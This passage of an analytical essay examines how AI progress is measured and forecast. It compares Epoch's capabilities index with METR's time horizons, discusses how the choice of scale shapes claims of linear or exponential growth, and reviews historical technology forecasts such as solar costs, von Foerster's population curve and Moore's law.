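AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took 49 years to go from beginner level to better than the best human. This period starts in 1957, when an early program may have played at about 800, a typical beginner's rating, and ends in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the SSDF list, above Kasparov's record of 2851. The end date is well documented, but the 1957 rating comes from a chart whose sources AI Impacts could not find. Still, programs were certainly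 within the human range by 1968, when Mac Hack VI had a rating of 1529, close to the American average, and they took another 38 years to pass the best human.

This counts against the view that machines will go from ordinary to superhuman ability almost at once. Grace adds that backgammon took about two decades, and suggests that if general ability consists of many skills that each cross the human range slowly, general ability should cross it slowly too. But she also calculates very roughly, from the correlation between brain size and intelligence, that doubling a human brain would add 300 points at chess, compared with 30 to 60 for doubling a chess computer. If machines could be built on whatever principle makes brains scale so well, they might cross the range much faster. Each step in that calculation is uncertain, as she acknowledges.

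The human range in chess is also unusually wide because a champion differs from a beginner by decades of study as well as by talent. The 49 years therefore do not measure the gap between an average mind and an exceptional one, or how fast a machine can learn. In 2017 AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, taught itself to play at a superhuman level in hours, after researchers had spent decades finding the methods and waiting for the hardware.

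Human players improved only a little in the meantime. The highest rating rose from Bobby Fischer's 2785 to Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014, and programs gained that much in about two years. Some of the human gain may be due to the programs, because top players now study with them, and Carlsen has called AlphaZero his "hero". In chess, at least, the assumption that people improve more slowly than technology was correct by a wide margin.

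### Human players after the crossing

People can now beat a top program only with a head start, and even a head start is not always enough. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the program Komodo 5–1 when it started each game without a knight. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, started two pawns ahead in another match that year and managed only three draws in eight games.

Yet people still run chess. The World Chess Federation awards the titles and publishes the ratings, and its world champion is a person. The machines' owners and opponents also decided whether they would play. For the 2002 match against Deep Fritz, Kramnik obtained a copy of the program to practise against and a promise that its code would not change before the match. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, IBM refused him a rematch and dismantled the machine.

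Felten concluded in Princeton CITP's discussion of his post that near-perfect chess programs make very little difference to human life. A reader, Michael Morehouse, replied that this would change if machines were equally good at running a country or an economy, because people would want as many copies as they could get. Chess differs from those jobs because a program needs power over only the pieces to win, and spectators who want to watch people compete have no reason to replace the players with machines. A machine that managed an economy would need authority over money and staff to do its job.

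Kasparov hoped that people and programs would play better together than either could alone, and introduced "advanced chess", in which a player consults a program during the game but chooses the moves. Human judgment could still add something in 2002, when Kramnik won two games against Deep Fritz by playing for slow advantages that lay beyond its search. But Regan's argument about draws applies to these teams too. If a program can draw 95 percent of its games against any opponent, no team can be more than 17 rating points better than it, however good the human's advice. Teams therefore probably have at most a small advantage over the best programs, although this is inferred from the mathematics and not from a series of matches. The human still chooses every move, but as the program gets closer to perfect play, overruling it is more and more likely to be a mistake.

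## Whether AI progress is linear depends on how it is measured

The general ability of AI models has no agreed rating scale like the one used in chess. One of the two best-known substitutes, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), has risen roughly in a straight line since 2024, by 14 or 15 points a year. The other, the time horizon published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has doubled every few months over the same period. Progress in the same models therefore looks linear when measured by the index and exponential when measured by time horizon.

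### How Epoch builds its index

Researchers usually test AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100 percent. The research institute Epoch AI therefore combines about 50 benchmarks into one number per model. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

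score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The factor α, called discrimination, measures how sharply a benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent, a model 2 units higher scores 88 percent, and a model 1 unit lower scores 27 percent.

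Epoch estimates all three quantities, C, D and α, by finding the values that best reproduce the results of about 200 models. Most of the models have results on only a minority of the benchmarks, so the index often compares two models indirectly, through other models that have some benchmarks in common with each.

The results do not determine where the scale starts or how large a point is. The predictions stay the same if we add 100 to every capability and every difficulty, or if we divide them all by 10 and multiply every α by 10. In the Effective Altruism Forum essay *General capability – and capabilities generally – have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) points out that Epoch once gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150, only because Epoch chose a different scale.

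According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), the leading score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch reports that the score grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. The graph is therefore closer to two straight lines that meet in 2024 than to a single line.

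### How METR measures time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which expresses AI ability in human working time. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check whether a solution works.

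METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on every task, checks for cheating, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

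Here t is the time people need for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as Epoch's, with log h as the model's capability and log t as the task's difficulty, but METR measures difficulty directly by timing people. If β is 1, the logarithms are natural and a model's time horizon is one hour, the model has an 80 percent chance of completing a 15-minute task, a 50 percent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20 percent chance of completing a four-hour task.

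A time horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The model's chance of success is about even across two-hour tasks as a whole, but it varies widely between them. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are also for people new to the project. An employee who already knew it would usually finish sooner, so METR thinks its figures overstate how long an expert needs.

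Kwa and colleagues found that the leading time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though later estimates are closer to four months.

Time horizon estimates for recent models are very uncertain. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but when METR added it to the graph in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks.

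To find the task length at which a model starts to fail, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it had few of those left. This shortage also makes small decisions by the analysts matter more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent but changed those of older models less.

METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results in November. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff found none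 of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### How one record can have three shapes

The same AI progress can be linear on one measure and exponential on another. For example, a series of AI models that all take the same benchmark could gain 15 index points every year while its time horizon doubles every six months.

| Year | Index | Time horizon | Benchmark score |
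|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 minute | 5 percent |
| 1 | 115 | 4 minutes | 12 percent |
| 2 | 130 | 16 minutes | 27 percent |
| 3 | 145 | about 1 hour | 50 percent |
| 4 | 160 | about 4 hours | 73 percent |
| 5 | 175 | about 17 hours | 88 percent |
| 6 | 190 | about 68 hours | 95 percent |

The index is linear, the time horizon is exponential and the benchmark score is an S-curve, although all three columns describe the same models.

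A benchmark score flattens near the top because few questions are left to get right, so the flattening does not show that AI is improving more slowly. In the table, the benchmark score rises by 23 percentage points in year 4 and only 7 in year 6, while the index gains 15 points in both years. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a blog post, takes the flattening as evidence of a slowdown, but it correctly objects to fitting exponential curves to percentage scores. One such curve, for a benchmark of professional tasks called GDPval, doubled every 237 days and would have passed 100 percent in April 2026, which is impossible.

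The real figures for the index and the time horizon follow a similar pattern. Lee gives time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Between GPT-4 and o1, the ECI rose by 16.5 points while the time horizon grew tenfold. Between o1 and GPT-5, the ECI rose by 7.7 points while the time horizon grew four- or fivefold. The ECI therefore rose by 3 to 5 points for each doubling of the time horizon.

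Lewis shows that METR's results also contain a straight line. He compared each model's time horizon with its raw score, the share of METR's tasks that it completed, and found that the time horizon doubles with about every 6 percentage points added to the score. The reason is easier to see in a simplified test of ten tasks, which take people 1, 2, 4, 8 minutes and so on up to 512. If a model completes every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, each further task adds 10 percentage points to its score and doubles the length it can manage. If models complete one more task every four months, their scores rise linearly and their time horizons rise exponentially. METR's tasks are spaced less neatly, but Lewis finds that they are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale of the time they take people.

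The choice between the two can greatly change how large progress sounds. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, take a doubling time of seven months and conclude that within six years AI systems will be "over 1000 times as capable", though they add that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. Six years is about ten doublings, which by Lewis's conversion is a gain of about 60 percentage points on METR's tasks. Few people would describe a rise from 30 to 90 percent as a thousandfold increase in capability.

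### Why neither measure has equal steps

Describing AI progress as linear or speeding up requires an interval scale, on which every unit is the same size. The Celsius scale is an example, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property.

Epoch's index uses the logistic function to set the size of a step. If α is 1, going from 50 to 73 percent on a benchmark counts as one unit, and so does going from 88 to 95 percent. If Epoch had used a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent, the first gain would count as about three times the second. Lewis notes that Epoch tried such a line and that it fitted the results about as well. He considers the choice of curve a minor problem, because another reasonable curve would change the gaps between particular models without changing the overall picture much.

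He is more worried that Epoch uses the same curve shape for every benchmark, varying only its position and steepness. If each benchmark could have its own shape, the results would show only which models are more capable, not by how much. If one instead assumed that all benchmarks are equally steep, the index would work like Elo ratings, and each point would change the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. But that would make the steps equal only for answering benchmark questions. We still wouldn't know how much better a model had become at mathematics itself, just as we can measure a footballer's sprinting speed exactly without knowing how much a faster sprint improves his play.

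Time horizons raise a different problem. They measure time on a scale with equal units and a true zero, but ability may not rise in proportion to them. Lewis compares Claude Opus 4.5, which he lists at 293 minutes, with Opus 4.6 at 719. If ability were proportional to the time horizon, the advance from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress computer scientists made from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The 80 percent time horizon gives a less extreme result, but the step is still 40 percent as large as all earlier progress.

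Lewis thinks that the exponential growth in time horizons comes from how people work. As a task becomes harder, the time a person needs for it multiplies, and a less able person needs several times as long as a more able one on the same task. Response times in psychological tests tend to follow this pattern. METR also found that its staff completed tasks from their own work about ten times as fast as the contractors did, so a two-hour task for the contractors would be a 12-minute task for the staff. If time grows exponentially with difficulty, a model that improves by equal steps in difficulty will have an exponentially growing time horizon.

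Someone who accepts this explanation might still prefer to count in hours, because employers pay for work by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might be worth twice as much. Lewis takes this suggestion seriously but finds little support for it. Time horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, but METR's studies of AI's effect on software engineers' productivity found results ranging from a 20 percent loss to a 20 percent gain, with many reservations about the gain.

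Equal percentage increases in time horizon may not represent equal progress in AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 of METR's tasks, without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

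Lewis reports that Epoch considers its index roughly linear in how impressive models are, though it accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. Epoch treats a change in slope as a real change in the pace of progress. It also checked the 2024 acceleration against other data, and found it in a group of mathematics benchmarks and in time horizons, but not in a benchmark called WeirdML.

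METR uses an exponential curve for time horizons because an exponential fit the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve did. It also found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, though at very different levels. These findings are good reasons to expect time horizons to keep growing exponentially for a while. But they do not show whether ability grows in proportion to time horizons, and METR says that an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI could do every job.

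Lewis probably goes too far in calling his conclusion "a counsel of despair", since he admits that people can often compare large differences without an interval scale. Most people would agree that the United States is much closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is, although nobody can measure democracy in equal units. Similarly, we can say that GPT-5 is far ahead of GPT-4 without knowing whether this advance was twice as large as the one before.

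### Whether progress really sped up in 2024

Both measures show faster progress from about 2024, but Lewis suggests that they may share a fault, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. In late 2024, AI companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. At about the same time, researchers published many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, areas where these models are especially strong.

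An index of AI progress can steepen just because its mix of benchmarks changes. Suppose that models steadily gain 20 points a year in reasoning and 8 points a year in everything else. An index that gives reasoning a quarter of the weight rises by 11 points a year. If new benchmarks raise that weight to three quarters, the index rises by 17 points a year. Lewis found that the benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones, which is what he would expect if the mix had shifted in this way.

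METR's tasks might produce a similar effect. The shortest ones, about a quarter of the total, are single steps in a programmer's work, while most of the others require many steps in a row. If a model's success rate on a single step rises from 90 to 95 percent, its chance of completing 20 such steps without a mistake rises from 12 to 36 percent. Steady improvement would therefore look slow while models were learning the short tasks and fast once they reached the long ones. The acceleration in METR's data does begin at about the time models had mastered the short tasks.

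Lewis also reports an odd result that supports this explanation. If one edits the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at all the short tasks it failed, its time horizon falls by about 25 percent. Those failures had made the fitted curve fall gradually. Without them, the curve drops more steeply and crosses 50 percent at a shorter task length, so the time horizon is shorter.

When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its new estimates for the same models showed a steeper trend. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 percent. Most of the new estimates lay within the old margins of error, so the earlier ones were not necessarily wrong, but the estimated doubling time depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

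The acceleration may still have been real. Lewis calls his own analysis "far from conclusive", since a real acceleration measured with sharper benchmarks would look the same. Fithian's result even suggests that progress after 2024 would stand out more on a scale based on difficulty for AI. From March 2023 to December 2024, the leading models went from 4-minute tasks to 40-minute tasks, but across most of that range longer tasks are hardly more difficult. They then went from 40 minutes to about 12 hours in 14 months, and in that range difficulty does rise with length.

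Comparing companies could help distinguish the explanations. If the tests cause the bend, each company's line should get steeper when its models reach a certain score, whatever the date. If something sped up AI research in general in 2024, all the lines should bend at about the same time, even for companies whose models were far behind.

By November 2026, METR had spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, which had earlier found no sustained twofold acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's own version of the ECI 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate includes unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public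 models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace.

The figure of 1.9 is a ratio of two slopes, so it measures the acceleration correctly only if a point on the index represented as much progress in 2026 as in 2024. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 does not include uncertainty about that assumption. METR's conclusion that AI caused most of the acceleration also draws on other evidence, such as interviews with employees, but the estimated size of the acceleration depends on the index.

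### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

Three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania used METR's results to argue that progress may soon level off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took the 15 models that had led the field when they came out, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons:

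h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here d is a model's release date and γ is the ceiling. The other two parameters set how fast the curve rises and when it reaches its turning point, after which the yearly gains shrink. Ge and colleagues found that the turning point had already passed, on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had argued that there was no sign of a slowdown.

Their curve fits the data closely. Its mean squared error is 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, so it typically misses by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18. But Ge and colleagues warn that this comparison is unfair. They tested the curve on the same 15 models they used to fit it, and it has three adjustable numbers while the exponential has two. They also chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the time horizon.

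Whether a curve is fitted in minutes or in logarithms changes which errors count most. Suppose a curve underestimates a time horizon of 4 minutes by half and one of 160 minutes by a tenth, so that the errors are 2 minutes and 16 minutes. In squared minutes, the second error counts 64 times as much as the first, but in squared logarithms, the first counts about 40 times as much as the second. The S-curve, which was fitted in minutes, therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, while the exponential, which was fitted in logarithms, depends on the whole period since 2019.

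The turning point also depends on the scale. An S-curve plotted in minutes gets steeper until June 2025 and flatter afterwards. The same curve flattens from the start on a logarithmic scale, because its percentage growth rate falls continuously, reaching half its initial value at the turning point. The turning point therefore need not reflect any particular event in June 2025.

Later models appear to have exceeded the ceiling this S-curve implies. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at its turning point. GPT-5 came out two months after this curve's turning point with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling could hardly be much above four and a half hours. METR's larger set of tasks gives GPT-5 a longer time horizon, which would raise the ceiling to about seven hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, the month in which Ge and colleagues published their paper, although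 the lower end of its interval, 5 hours, is below the seven-hour ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours. Measurements at that length are unreliable, but its true time horizon would have to be less than half the measured one for the curve to hold.

Ge and colleagues offer a second model, which they think explains the trend better. It multiplies two S-curves, one for language models' basic ability and one for their reasoning. Growth can look exponential for longer in this model because one curve can rise quickly as the other levels off. This resembles Kurzweil's account of successive computing methods, except that he expected new methods to keep arriving. The fitted model puts the turning point for basic ability on 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

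This forecast has not done well so far either. METR's November results still showed exponential improvement in some abilities, and the leading ECI score in September was 17 points above GPT-5's. But the November results use different tasks, and the model predicts a plateau only if no further breakthrough comes. If progress continues, the model's defenders can attribute it to a third technology. This makes the model hard to refute, and of little use for forecasting unless someone can predict breakthroughs.

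The paper is more convincing in its narrower aim of showing how fragile forecasts of continued exponential growth are. Ge and colleagues say that such growth is plausible. METR rejects S-curves partly for a similar reason. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. The failure of one estimate therefore shows that data from the rising part of a curve are a poor guide to where the ceiling is, not that there is no ceiling.

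### What a change of scale leaves intact

Even if nobody knows the right scale for AI ability, some conclusions hold on every scale that keeps the models in the same order. Switching between such scales, as Felten does with Elo ratings, changes neither the order of the models nor the date on which one of them passes a human score on the same test.

Time lags also stay the same when the scale changes. If one company's models reach a certain level nine months after another's, the lag is nine months on every scale. But whether progress is linear, exponential or speeding up depends on the scale, and so do the dates that people predict by extending a line into the future.

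Suppose a machine scores 10, 20 and 40 in years 0, 1 and 2, and humans score 160. If the machine's score keeps doubling, it reaches 160 in year 4. If it keeps rising by 20 points a year, as it did in the last year, it reaches 160 in year 8. Both forecasts fit steady progress. Converting the scores to other scales and repeating the last yearly gain on each scale produces an even wider range of forecasts.

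| Scale | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Human score | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings since year 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | year 4 |
| Original score | 10 | 20 | 40 | 160 | year 8 |
| Square of the score | 100 | 400 | 1,600 | 25,600 | year 22 |

The three forecasts in the table start from the same results but differ by 18 years. Each was made by extending a straight line on a different scale, and a straight line on one scale is a curve on another. Redrawing a single forecast on another scale would not change its date.

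To choose between these dates, a forecaster needs a reason to expect one pattern to continue, such as knowing what drives the improvement or having a record of successful predictions with that measure. Calling progress "steady" is not such a reason. This problem matters less for the argument that machines will eventually overtake people, because that argument does not depend on a date.

Comparing AI with humans requires a human score, and the two measures of AI offer little help in finding one. Epoch's index has no human level marked on it. METR's scale rates tasks by how long they take people, but people also fail some of the tasks they try, and Lewis puts the time horizon of METR's own contractors at about an hour and a half. By that standard, AI models passed skilled professionals in 2025. Yet companies still employed software engineers, because much of their work is unlike METR's tasks.

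Changing the tasks, unlike changing the scale, can alter which model is ahead and whether machines have passed people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real internal research tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, then, the agents succeeded about half the time on tasks of two to four hours, although METR had already measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours in the spring. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

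Researchers draw different conclusions about the pace from such data. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task OpenAI's agents can complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have if METR's trend had continued. Progress looks faster at a lower success rate. The agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. An employer who needs reliable work would care more about Naam's figure, while someone who can easily check the results and discard the failures might care more about the figure for the lower success rate.

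## How far past trends can be trusted to continue

The costs of ordinary products such as transistors, solar panels and beer provide the best evidence of how often trend forecasts come true. Researchers can make a forecast using only the data available at some past date, then compare it with what happened. Trends in these costs were informative up to twenty years ahead, but the errors grew quickly as the forecasts looked further ahead.

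### Tests on many technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on the costs of 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. One was a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year:

cost = B × e^(−mt)

Another was Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936. Here cost depends on x, the total number of units ever produced:

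cost = B × x^(−w)

Under Wright's law, if the exponent w is 0.32, cost falls by 20 percent each time total production doubles. Progress would therefore stop if production stopped, whereas under Moore's law it comes with the passing of time.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as good because production usually grew by a constant percentage each year. If total production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the cost falls by about 7 percent a year and both laws give the same forecast. Nagy and colleagues had too few cases of production growing in any other way to tell which law was right. Their data on falling costs come from periods when production was growing, so they are weak evidence of what would happen to a technology if investment in it stalled.

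Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. They treat progress as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change (the drift) and n is a random shock. Suppose a cost that normally falls by 10 percent a year rises by 10 percent in one year instead. Someone who fits a fixed trend line expects the cost to return to that line. In a random walk the cost has no tendency to return to it, so the next forecast starts from the new, higher cost.

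If a forecaster knows the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the average squared error, in units of the squared yearly noise, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ is there because shocks accumulate. The term τ²/m comes from misjudging the drift, since a small mistake in the yearly rate adds up over the years. The fraction in front corrects for having to estimate the noise as well. Taking square roots gives the typical error in multiples of the estimated yearly noise.

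| Years ahead | 5 yearly changes known | 16 known | 33 known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 14 | 7.2 | 5.9 |

Forecasting from a short record barely increases the error one year ahead but more than doubles it twenty years ahead. METR's series of AI time horizons begins in 2019, so the figures near the left of the table apply to long forecasts from it.

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against about 6,400 forecasts for 53 technologies. The actual squared errors were roughly twice as large as the formula predicts, because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another like it. Once they allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well for nearly every forecast length from one to twenty years. They also found that technologies that improve faster have noisier trends, which would make a fast-improving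 technology like AI harder to forecast.

"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" makes extrapolation look somewhat more reliable than it is in practice. It started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to drop. The price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years, while the cost of a watt of solar capacity fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. In forecasts more than about eleven years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, though few of the records were long enough to test this.

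Expert forecasts are not obviously more reliable than extrapolations of past trends. Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* calls the technology forecasts in the magazine *MIT Technology Review* poor and suggests that tracking which technologies are becoming economically feasible might work better.

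### A worked forecast for solar panels

Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes to work from, with an average fall of about 10 percent a year and yearly noise of about 15 percent. Their method gives these forecasts, in 2013 dollars:

| Year | Central forecast | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.27 | $0.06 to $1.28 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

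In the forecast for 2030, the highest price in the range is about 60 times the lowest, and there is a 5 percent chance that panels will cost more than they did in 2013. By 2024, partly because of a glut, panels were selling on the world market for roughly 10 cents a watt, which was well below the central forecast but inside the range.

Nagy and colleagues had made a similar forecast for electricity from household solar systems, using data up to 2009. They expected it to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two either way, and 2 cents in 2030, with a typical error of a factor of five.

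The same method can estimate when one technology will become cheaper than another, which is the question Andy Jones raised about engines and horses. Farmer and Lafond consider a rival technology that initially costs a third as much as solar panels and has no price trend. If we simplify further and hold the rival's price fixed, the chance that solar is cheaper is about 10 percent after 5 years, 50 percent after 11 and 78 percent after 20. So even with a trend this well documented, a forecaster can be fairly confident that solar will become cheaper and still be wrong about the date by a decade.

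### The population forecast for November 2026

In 1960 the Austrian-American scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Most animal populations grow more slowly as they become crowded. Von Foerster's group argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might grow at a higher percentage rate. (Kremer later explained a similar feedback by the number of inventors.) The curve that fitted best was

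N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. This is very nearly hyperbolic growth, and it reaches infinity when t is 2026.87. The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, a Friday in 2026. It was also von Foerster's birthday, and Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, calls the choice of day a joke. The group gave the year a margin of 5.5 years either way.

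The curve typically missed the 24 estimates by about 7 percent, a close fit for figures spanning nearly two thousand years. The table compares the curve with dates from Our World in Data's *Population Growth*.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 0.58 billion | 0.6 billion |
| 1805 | 0.85 billion | 1 billion |
| 1927 | 1.9 billion | 2 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion |
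| 2022 | 42 billion | 8 billion |

For three decades after 1960, the actual population was slightly above the curve. Umpleby titled a 1987 paper "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says that this was still true in 1994. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) says the population began to fall short of the curve in about 1993, but *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) says the divergence had become evident by the late 1970s.

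Growth rates may explain the disagreement. The formula requires population to grow by 1.5 percent a year in 1960, 2.1 percent in 1980 and 14 percent in 2020. According to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, the actual rate peaked at over 2 percent in 1963 and had fallen below 1 percent by 2020. By 1980 it was already lower than the formula required, but the population was still above the formula's curve, which took more than a decade to catch up. Someone watching only the total would therefore have thought the forecast was doing well thirty years after the growth rate peaked.

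Von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. Time reported that he used the equation to get attention, and his group wanted governments to bring the birth rate down to about half its level at the time. IBTimes UK notes that the birth rate is now slightly less than half that level. A forecast meant as a warning can fail because people change their behavior, whether or not they heard the warning.

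Yakovenko fitted the curve again with data up to 2023. Hyperbolic growth describes the years from 1700 to 2000 well, and the date at which the curve reaches infinity moves only to 2030. But it doesn't describe the years since 2000 or the period before 1700, when population grew along a much slower curve. He proposes a new formula in which population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062, when United Nations demographers expect about 10 billion. Although the new formula fits three centuries of data well, its peak already looks too low. He uses a population of 8.06 billion for 2023, and at that year's growth rate of 0.9 percent, population would have passed 8.23 billion around the end of 2025.

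### Moore's law and the speed of airliners

Moore's law in its original sense, about the number of transistors on a chip, has one of the best records of any technological forecast. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. Thorstad's transistor counts for 1972 and 2022 are 25 doublings apart, which is exactly the revised rate. (The 2022 chip consists of two pieces of silicon joined together. Counting only one of them leaves 24 doublings.)

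For decades, as transistors shrank, processors held more of them and ran at higher clock speeds. In the mid-2000s clock speeds stalled at around 4 billion cycles a second because faster chips overheated. A forecast based on the earlier history would have been right about the number of transistors in 2022 but far too high for clock speed. Programmers could no longer rely on rising clock speeds and had to learn to divide work among many processors.

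Airliner speed roughly tripled in 22 years and then stopped rising. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 200 miles an hour, and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at nearly 600. If speed had kept tripling every 22 years, airliners would now fly at about 18,000 miles an hour, fast enough to orbit the Earth. If it had kept rising by about 400 miles an hour every 22 years, they would fly at about 1,800. The Boeing 787, a modern long-distance airliner, cruises at about 560.

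Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, which made faster flight expensive but not impossible. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. Few airlines wanted it because it burned so much fuel per passenger and its sonic boom was so unwelcome over land. Manufacturers kept improving airliners in ways that customers would pay for, such as fuel use and safety. A forecaster in 1958 would have needed to know what airlines would want, which a graph of past speeds could not show.

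### Kurzweil's dated predictions

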